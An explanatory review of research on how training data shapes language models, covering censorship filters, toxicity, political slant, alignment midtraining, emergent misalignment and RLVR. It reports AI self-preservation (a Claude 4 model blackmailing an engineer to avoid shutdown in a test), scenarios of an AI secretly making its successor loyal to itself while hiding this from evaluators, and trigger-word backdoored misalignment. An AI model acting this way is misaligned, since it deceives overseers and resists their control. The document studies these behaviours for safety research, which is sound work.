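The same filtering that removes virology from a model's pretraining data can also remove accounts of a massacre. Ball and Hackemann argue that techniques for making AI safe can serve any purpose, so whoever chooses the values decides whether the techniques protect people or control them. Of the methods they examine, pretraining filters make the deepest change, because a model can't report an event missing from its pretraining data unless someone supplies the information later.

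Citing the Financial Times, Ball and Hackemann describe Chinese companies that begin by removing "problematic" information from their training data and compiling lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Censorship of the web can also affect models whose developers did not intend to censor them. Western models give somewhat censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the state's influence on the available Chinese text.

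Ball and Hackemann's own comparison of methods is the best starting point for a reply to their concern about censorship. Filtering pretraining data takes enormous computing power and control of the whole training process. A government that can force a company to retrain its model can also order it to add refusals or hidden instructions, which take much less computing power and are easier to change. It could also use basic keyword filters, which don't depend on safety research. Abandoning research on filters would therefore give up a useful protection while doing little to hinder a determined censor. Ball and Hackemann don't propose this. They want competition between many different models, better auditing, public education, and more attention from researchers to how others might use their work.

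The reply is weaker against precise filters than against crude ones. A keyword list that deletes every page mentioning a protest also deletes a lot of harmless history, which makes the model worse and may reveal the censorship. Token removal would do less damage to neighbouring subjects. It would also be harder for users to notice than a chatbot's refusal to discuss an event, which at least reveals that the topic is forbidden. Outside auditors could test for such gaps, but this would be easier if developers published which subjects they had removed.

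Developers can also filter out toxic language or stories about AI systems that turn against people, in the hope of changing how a model behaves rather than what it knows.

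## How training text shapes behaviour and values

Removing toxic text from the training data makes a model less likely to write insults and threats, but also worse at recognising them. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in models with 1.5 billion weights in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They scored the documents in C4, an older web dataset, with Perspective, a tool that rates text for profanity, insults and threats. They removed every document above a chosen score and trained a model on the rest.

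Stricter toxicity filters made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. This gap in recognition remained even after every model was fine-tuned on labelled examples. The model that recognised toxic text best was trained on data filtered the opposite way, with the least toxic documents removed.

The strictest filter removed 39% of the text and lowered scores on question-answering tests by about 2.7% on average. Most of those tests had nothing to do with toxicity, so some of the loss may come from having less text. But the opposite filter removed 8% of the text, and scores rose by 1.7%.

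Toxic text can be well written. Longpre and colleagues found that books contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources they examined, yet the quality classifier ranked them among the highest-quality sources. Filtering the training text for quality alone made the models' output more toxic.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

These experiments are from 2023, and they leave out most of post-training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether training a model on more abusive text makes it easier to detoxify afterwards. They trained models with a billion weights on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so models trained on more 4chan text still got the same amount of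 clean text.

Their reason for expecting a benefit is geometrical. A network represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept $i$ by

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is an arrow of length 1 along that concept's direction. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.6 with the direction for medical talk about the body. Pushing the network's activity one unit away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.6 units away from medicine. In a toy network with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, the overlap for a rare pattern fell as the researchers added more examples of it.

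The language models showed something similar. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of single components of the network. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none, but more of the components produced very accurate classifiers. That matters for steering, which shifts the activity of the 30 components with the most accurate classifiers away from toxicity while the model writes.

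The table shows how toxic the models' continuations of a set of test prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

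Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment it was the less toxic of the two, though with supervised fine-tuning the difference was too small to matter much. Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering made it only slightly worse and still left it less toxic than the clean model under strong steering.

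Steered models were least toxic when 4chan text made up 10% of their training data. Higher percentages made them more toxic, but still less toxic than the steered model trained on clean data. With preference tuning, scores were about equally good at 10% and 15% and worse at 20%.

The 10% figure may not apply to other models. The models tested were small, and Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right amount by experiment. The approach also seems a poor fit for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can turn off the steering and use the more toxic model without it.

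### Political opinions

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model also picks up opinions from its training text. They continued pretraining two older models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on news or Reddit posts from the American left, centre or right. Then they measured how far each model agreed with the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test that places people on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10.

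Training on left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and training on right-leaning text moved them right. RoBERTa went from about 3 to about −3 on the social scale after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most of the other shifts were small. The slant also affected how well the models detected hate speech after fine-tuning. Those trained on left-leaning text were better at spotting hatred of groups such as Black and gay people, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at spotting hatred of white people and men.

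Post-training also changes the opinions a model expresses. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers to American opinion polls with the answers of different groups of people. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while models tuned on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. This second pattern therefore comes at least partly from post-training, not just from pretraining text such as Reddit posts.

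More recent work suggests that pre-training and post-training can also influence a model in the same direction. In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in both stages, and the models' positions on policy questions tended to match the more common position in the data. This is a correlation, so it can't show which stage produced the models' positions.

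Findings about a model's values depend on how researchers ask the questions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models often answered the Political Compass test differently when they could write freely instead of picking an option, and that small changes in wording could change the answer. Multiple-choice tests of values have the same weakness when the questions are about AI.

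### Stories about AI systems

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive their makers, from stories about HAL 9000 to research papers on how a real system might do it. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model may draw partly on this writing to predict what an AI would do next. If so, writing about dangerous AI could help produce it, a possibility known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

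Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this idea, using models with 6.9 billion weights. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action is misaligned, meaning that it serves the AI's own ends against the intentions of its developers or users. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own goals while hiding this from evaluators.

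The four main models differed only in what they read about AI:

- The baseline model trained on ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, a keyword list removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which covered most discussion of AI and of evil non-human minds. Repeats of other pages filled the gap.
- A third model trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which an AI takes the misaligned action.
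- A fourth trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which an AI considers the same situation and acts well.

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens and included news reports, research papers, textbook chapters, film plots and science fiction. About 2,800 documents of each kind were written for each of 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and podcasts. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook on AI safety and had no documents written for them, so they test whether the effect extends to situations the documents did not cover.

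The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns are for the same models after post-training, with an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Text about AI in the training data | Base model, covered scenarios | Base model, held-out scenarios | Post-trained, covered | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
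| Most AI text removed | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Aligned AI added | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in high-stakes situations, so it had few examples, good or bad, to learn from. The effect of the good examples also carried over to the held-out scenarios, but these cover the same kinds of risk and the same model wrote them, so they don't differ much from the training examples.

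The table is weaker evidence that bad examples do harm than it looks. Choosing at random between the two options would give the misaligned action 50% of the time, so 45% and 51% may both be close to guessing. The effect is clearer when the documents were added late in training. Documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned actions on the covered scenarios to 67% when they were added only in midtraining, and to 73.5% when they were added in a short stage after midtraining. Documents about aligned AI in that last stage lowered the rate to 1%. These late additions used about a tenth as much synthetic text as adding documents throughout training.

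### The model that ended up better than the baseline

After post-training, the model whose training data had included text about misaligned AI throughout chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation that Li and colleagues gave for the 4chan result, that a model with a clear concept of bad behaviour is easier to train not to behave badly.

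I find this only half convincing, because the models trained on the same documents late ended at 42% and 43%, well above the baseline. If a clear concept of misbehaviour were enough, those models should have improved too. Perhaps a concept learned early is easier to override than a habit learned last. The result could also be chance, since each condition was run only once. Repeats were impractical because a run took about 20,000 hours on a top-end chip.

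The documents about aligned AI modestly reduced ability. The average score over seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared late in training. Most of the four-point drop came from two tests, one of easy science questions and one of physical common sense, where scores fell by 11 points each.

Tice and colleagues also tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, among them a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The novels were much less effective than the documents built around the test scenarios. Much of a novel is plot and scenery, and its situations look nothing like those in the test.

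The 9% has limits as a guide for developers. It comes from choices between two written options, which are very different from acting badly over hours of real work, and models of this size can't do such work anyway. The post-training had no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful requests, not about AI systems that deceive or seek power. The most serious limit is that OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models of about the same size, which had no such documents added, scored 8% and 13% on the covered scenarios with the same instruction. The comparison between the four models still shows that the text had an effect, but a good conventional training process seems to achieve about the same result without it.

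### Trying it on larger models

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tested the same documents using three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI, one on the same number about misaligned AI, and one on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

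On the two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together and much better than in the original experiment. This order did not hold on the other tests. In chat tests, the two models trained on text about AI behaviour mostly did about equally well, and at least as well as the model trained without it. On a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on text about misaligned AI did best. When the models acted as agents, for example on impossible coding tasks that test whether they cheat, their average scores did not differ significantly.

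OpenAI tentatively suggests that both kinds of document make alignment more prominent to the model, and that this may matter more than whether the AI in the story behaves well. The extra stage used about 340 million tokens and only this one collection, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from better documents or more of them.

Anthropic reports much better results with its own text. In a fictional test scenario, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to safety training that covered conversations but hardly any work with tools. They think that where that training was lacking, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in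 a scenario had a name other than Claude.

Anthropic trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories in which an AI acts in line with it, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. The model's blackmail rate in tests fell from 65% to 19%. Training on just 14 million tokens of the stories also reduced misaligned behaviour significantly, although they weren't written to address blackmail or the other test situations. The improvement persisted after reinforcement learning, and Anthropic now uses such documents to train Claude.

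Fiction worked here but failed for Tice and colleagues. The models here were presumably much larger, and the stories followed a detailed account of how the AI should behave. Either difference could explain the contrast, and no experiment has separated them. The results also come from a company testing its own products, and a 19% blackmail rate is still high.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on conversations about ethical dilemmas was a more efficient remedy than training on documents. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists temptation lowered its rate of misaligned behaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%, while transcripts in which the AI also explained its values lowered it to about 3%. Just 3 million tokens of the dilemma conversations, in which Claude gives a user careful advice, did at least as well. Most of that benefit depended on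 having Claude rewrite the advice to fit the constitution; without that step, the rate was 19%.

A related method trains models, before fine-tuning, on documents that explain the reasons for a behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) describes models that developed different values after identical fine-tuning because earlier documents had explained the same behaviour differently. According to Anthropic, adding 41 million tokens of such documents helped at every amount of fine-tuning tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

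### How easily later training overrides the documents

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough outside test, and its results are less encouraging. In its invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show which motive was right.

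When the two motives later favoured different crews, the documents determined which crew the model chose. A model with 110 billion weights, trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, followed it 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose the cheap crew against the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

In conversation, though, the two versions were hard to tell apart, so a developer who only talked to the model would have missed the change. Both could recite the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate.

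Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. The charter documents made almost no difference in a smaller model that learned the task this way without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheap crew.

The models also often broke rules that the later examples left out. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared only in the documents. The largest model followed these two 53% of the time, up from 19% without the documents, and a 27-billion-weight model followed them 37% of the time, up from 26%. In a second test, documents described an imaginary Python 4, in which every line ends in two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Training on examples that used half of the new rules made the models less likely to follow the other half.

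This result weakens the hope that good text will cover the situations developers forget. Assigning crews to ships matters much less than whether to deceive people, though, most conditions had only one run, and Baines and colleagues expect that the leading companies have better methods than the published ones. But real post-training data are large and messy, and it doesn't sound unusual for 2% of the examples to conflict mildly.

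### Narrow training that spreads

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that training text can change behaviour it doesn't resemble, unlike in the earlier examples, where abusive text produced abuse and stories about AI affected how an AI acts. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples mentioned AI, power or harming people.

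The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. In unrelated conversations, it also wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and praised Nazis. On eight selected questions it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Open models are less prone to this, as *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes, but they aren't immune.

One of the control experiments shows why this is a problem for filtering by content. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the request, so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour disappeared. The model had apparently learned from the first set of examples that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users. A filter that judged only the code would score both datasets the same.

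In another variation, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger word. The model then behaved badly in other conversations only when that word appeared, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem.

Pretraining text may still be part of the cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found a pattern of activity inside such models that rose sharply after the bad fine-tuning. In ordinary text, the same pattern was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. On this account, narrow training makes the model more likely to write like a kind of character it had already learned from pretraining text. The researchers could largely undo the damage with a few hundred good examples.

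Tice and colleagues found that training models on stories of well-behaved AI did not protect them from this. They note that the best defences come later in training. One is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction to the training examples that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour. The examples are then weaker evidence of how the assistant behaves without such an instruction, much as they were with the request for a security class. Tice and colleagues also cite work showing that the problem can arise in realistic reinforcement learning, where there is no bad document to filter out.

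Good behaviour learned in training can also carry over to new situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded an OpenAI model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report that the model improved on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training scenarios, and that the improvements held up when users tried to undermine them.

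### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe training data that, unlike the insecure code, seems to contain no flaws a careful reader could find. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

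The same thing happened with misalignment, a more worrying trait. When a model made misaligned by training on insecure code generated the numbers, the copy gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of the test questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect seems to need a teacher and a student that started from the same weights, and a short calculation shows why. Let both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's trait come from a small change $\delta$, so that its weights are $\theta_0+\delta$. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix that describes how the output responds to each weight. One step of training the student to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Comparing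 this with the teacher's own change gives

$$\delta\cdot(\eta J^{\top}J\delta)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input was about, even if it was just a list of numbers. If the student started from different weights, its outputs would respond differently to changes and the argument would fail. In the experiments, the owl preference generally did not pass between models of different families.

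That condition limits the danger for pretraining. Olmo 3's developers took most of their synthetic text from other companies' models, which started from different weights, so hidden traits shouldn't reach Olmo 3 by this route. A model can still copy any attitude that shows in the text. The risk from hidden traits is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from a closely related model, which is common in post-training. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on ethical advice that Sonnet 4 had written. It chose Sonnet 4 to write the advice over the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus was more prone to misaligned behaviour. Inspecting the advice would not have fully replaced that choice, because a filter applied to the whole dataset can still miss hidden traits of the model that wrote it.

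## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

In most of the training described so far, a model learns from text that a person or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it learns from its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. Those attempts could contain reasoning that nobody has written down, so RLVR might teach a model reasoning that its training text lacked. Researchers disagree about whether it does this or only makes the model more likely to use reasoning it had already learned.

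### How a model learns from its own attempts

For each practice problem, the model writes several attempts, often eight or sixteen, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program scores each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the above-average attempts more probable and the below-average ones less probable.

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), decides how strongly to reinforce attempt $i$ by computing its advantage:

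$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's score, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of all the scores. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.43, so each right attempt gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same value, including those in any bad steps on the way to a right answer.

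If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem, however close one attempt came. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model therefore learns least from the hardest problems, even though they could teach it the most. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight contains a success only 0.8% of the time. AlphaGo Zero avoided this difficulty in self-play because every finished game had a winner.

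### Counting problems solved at least once

To find out what a model can do at all, researchers let it try each problem many times. The measure pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A 2% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After RLVR, the model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

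| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1 attempt | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| After RLVR, 1 attempt | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Base model, 256 attempts | 99.4% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| After RLVR, 256 attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who asks each question once, but someone who can afford to generate 256 answers and can reliably check them would do better with the base model. Training has made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

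This is evidence about ability only if the number of attempts is realistic. With an astronomically large number, even random typing would produce a correct proof.

### The evidence that base models have the wider range

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that real models behaved somewhat like the one in the example. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and a Llama 3.1 model (8 billion) with versions trained with RLVR. They ran similar comparisons for coding and for questions about images, starting from models that had already learned to follow instructions.

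The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the percentage it solved.

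| Training steps | Practice problems, 1 attempt | Practice problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model's range narrowed far less than in the two-problem example. Its score on the new problems with 256 attempts fell by about 5 points, or about 43 problems, while its first-attempt score rose by 18 points. The loss also took time to appear. In a comparison of six training algorithms that included the 150-step model, three of the other models scored slightly higher than the base model with 256 attempts.

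Comparing which problems each model solved is more informative than comparing average scores. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

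The test seems able to detect a wider range of abilities when training produces one. A model trained instead on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model, stayed clearly ahead of its base model as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues conclude that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher, but that RLVR mostly makes it better at finding the ones it already has.

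Later work supports a weaker version of this conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level word problems that a model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that some questions had a verified solution only after RLVR, but more had one only before it. This evidence mostly favours the sceptics, but it makes their strongest claim, that RLVR adds nothing, hard to maintain.

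### Lucky guesses

Some of the base models' late successes could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A language model can also reason badly and still end on a plausible number.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On one set of school-level problems, the base model had solved 25 such questions, and 24 had at least one attempt with correct reasoning. On AIME, the figure was five of six, excluding one unclear case. They found the same pattern in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

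*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares a base model with 32 billion weights to its RLVR-trained version. When only the answers counted, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had reported. Under a stricter standard, an attempt counted only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights that checked each attempt several times. By that standard, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

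The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they came out after the base model's training data was collected. The advantage was less clear on two easier mathematics benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which may explain the Minerva result.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding right answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a fifth of the attempts at a problem reason correctly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest reach it 10% of the time. The average score is 0.26. Attempts with sound reasoning average far above that and flawed ones below it, so training favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. The argument fails where a bad habit happens to produce right answers, because training then reinforces the habit.

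The two checks are inconclusive. Yue and colleagues read only a few dozen cases by hand, while Wen and colleagues covered far more but relied on a model whose judgments were sometimes inconsistent. Lucky guesses probably explain part of why the base models catch up in mathematics. They don't explain the coding results well, although Wen and colleagues cite another team whose RLVR-trained model kept its lead on a coding benchmark.

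### Problems the base model never solved

Solving problems that the base model can't solve even with many attempts would be better evidence of new abilities. Studies that report such progress use different standards for what counts.

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that earlier experiments stopped too soon. It reports that much longer training produced new ways of solving its main examples, which are tasks the base model did poorly on, such as puzzles with letters arranged on a grid. But a model that does poorly on a task may still solve it occasionally. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* also acknowledges a loss in pass@k. The two camps overlap, since four of the eight researchers behind *The Invisible Leash?* had also worked on *ProRL*.

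Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, set a much higher standard. They used a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each robot carries. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither the language nor the solutions could have been in any model's pretraining text. In one group of puzzles, the task was to build a factory that accepts only tapes containing a given sequence of colours. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Its success rate may not have been zero, but it was very likely below about one in 4,000.

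Ordinary RLVR failed because the model never produced a success to reinforce. The researchers first gave partial credit, scoring each program by the share of its tests it passed. This helped initially, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test. They then switched back to all-or-nothing scoring. Fewer than 1% of programs succeeded for about 450 steps, and then the success rate suddenly climbed. The finished model could solve all the test puzzles.

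This is the clearest evidence here that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do something it practically never did before. The model saw no worked solutions, only test results for its own programs. It is less clear how well such a skill transfers to other problems. In tasks that involved simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of idea.

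Cai and colleagues counted a problem as newly solvable if the base model failed 256 times and the trained model succeeded at least once in 256 attempts. They repeated a three-part cycle three times:

- measure how many attempts each problem takes
- fine-tune the model on worked solutions from a teacher model to 20 problems near the limit of its ability
- apply ordinary RLVR to problems of suitable difficulty.

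Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models failed on 538 problems, counting a problem once for each model that failed on it. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

The teacher's solutions weaken this as evidence about reinforcement learning alone, since Yue and colleagues agree that a stronger teacher can widen a model's range. But the model presumably learned much of the rest from its own attempts, because there were only sixty worked solutions. A bigger worry is that some of the starting scores look too low. One of the five models scored 0% on AIME 2024 on its first attempt and 16.7% with 256 attempts, yet Wen and colleagues trusted the same DeepSeek model to check AIME solutions. The test conditions may have lowered its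 scores, for example by cutting off long answers. If so, some of the improvement may come from adapting to those conditions.

### Why a model's range might shrink and then grow

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that both camps may be right about different periods of training. They worked out how training changes the score from which a model computes each option's probability. If an option's advantage is its success rate minus the average, their result simplifies to

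$$\Delta z_v=\eta\,\pi(v)\,\big(R(v)-\bar R\big)$$

where $\Delta z_v$ is the expected change in option $v$'s score, $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\pi(v)$ is the option's current probability, $R(v)$ is how often it leads to a right answer, and $\bar R$ is the model's average success rate.

Suppose a model can begin a problem in three ways. It uses a familiar method 50% of the time, which works 60% of the time. It uses a poor method 49.9% of the time, which works 10% of the time. In the remaining 0.1% of attempts, it uses an unusual method that always works. The average success rate is about 35%. Training changes each method's score in proportion to how often the model uses it, multiplied by the difference between its success rate and the average. That product is 0.5 × 0.25 for the familiar method and 0.001 × 0.65 for the unusual one, so the familiar method's score rises about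 190 times as fast.

Later, when the poor method has almost disappeared, the average is close to 60% and the familiar method is no longer better than average. The unusual method still is, so each time the model tries it, its probability rises and the familiar method's falls. On this account, a short training run narrows the range of methods the model uses, and a long one can widen it again.

It is difficult to keep the model trying the unusual method for long enough. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the range was still shrinking after 450 steps. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one way exploration stops. Words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" often begin a new line of reasoning. Pretrained models use them in many places with low probability, but ordinary RLVR gradually eliminates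 these rare uses. When the researchers protected such words from being penalised too heavily, training stayed stable for 3,000 steps, and a model with 14 billion weights averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points more than with earlier methods.

Yao and colleagues' standard for a wider range is fairly easy to meet. For a given $k$, they count a correct answer as newly reachable once its probability exceeds $1/k$. If $k$ is 256, an answer whose probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200 would qualify, even though the base model could already produce it in principle.

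### How pretraining text sets the starting point

Most of these experiments use Qwen models, whose pretraining data is not public, so when a model solves a problem after 200 attempts, it is unclear whether it worked out the solution or remembered it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models (100 million weights) entirely on artificial arithmetic word problems. They could control the number of operations each problem required and its setting, such as a zoo or a school. An attempt counted only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

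The models first trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the first attempt but not pass@128, as the sceptics would expect. On longer problems it could also improve pass@128, by up to 42%, if the practice problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining. Practice problems with 11 to 14 operations also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Practice that was too easy or too hard didn't have this effect.

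Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested models on standard mathematics and coding problems, which the models' pretraining presumably covered well. Researchers who report new abilities mostly used unfamiliar puzzles.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the pretraining text and kept the reinforcement learning the same. During pretraining, the models saw problems of every length in one setting, such as the zoo, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in a second setting. The researchers varied how many of these simple problems the models saw. Half of the practice problems in reinforcement learning came from the second setting.

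When pretraining included none of these simple examples, or only 0.1%, the models couldn't apply their skills in the second setting. With 1%, they could solve problems there with up to 20 operations. The models therefore needed enough simple examples in the pretraining text to build on, but not the difficult solutions themselves. If this also holds for large models, filtering out nearly all text on a subject would make it harder to teach that subject later by reinforcement learning, which would help developers who filter out weapons knowledge.

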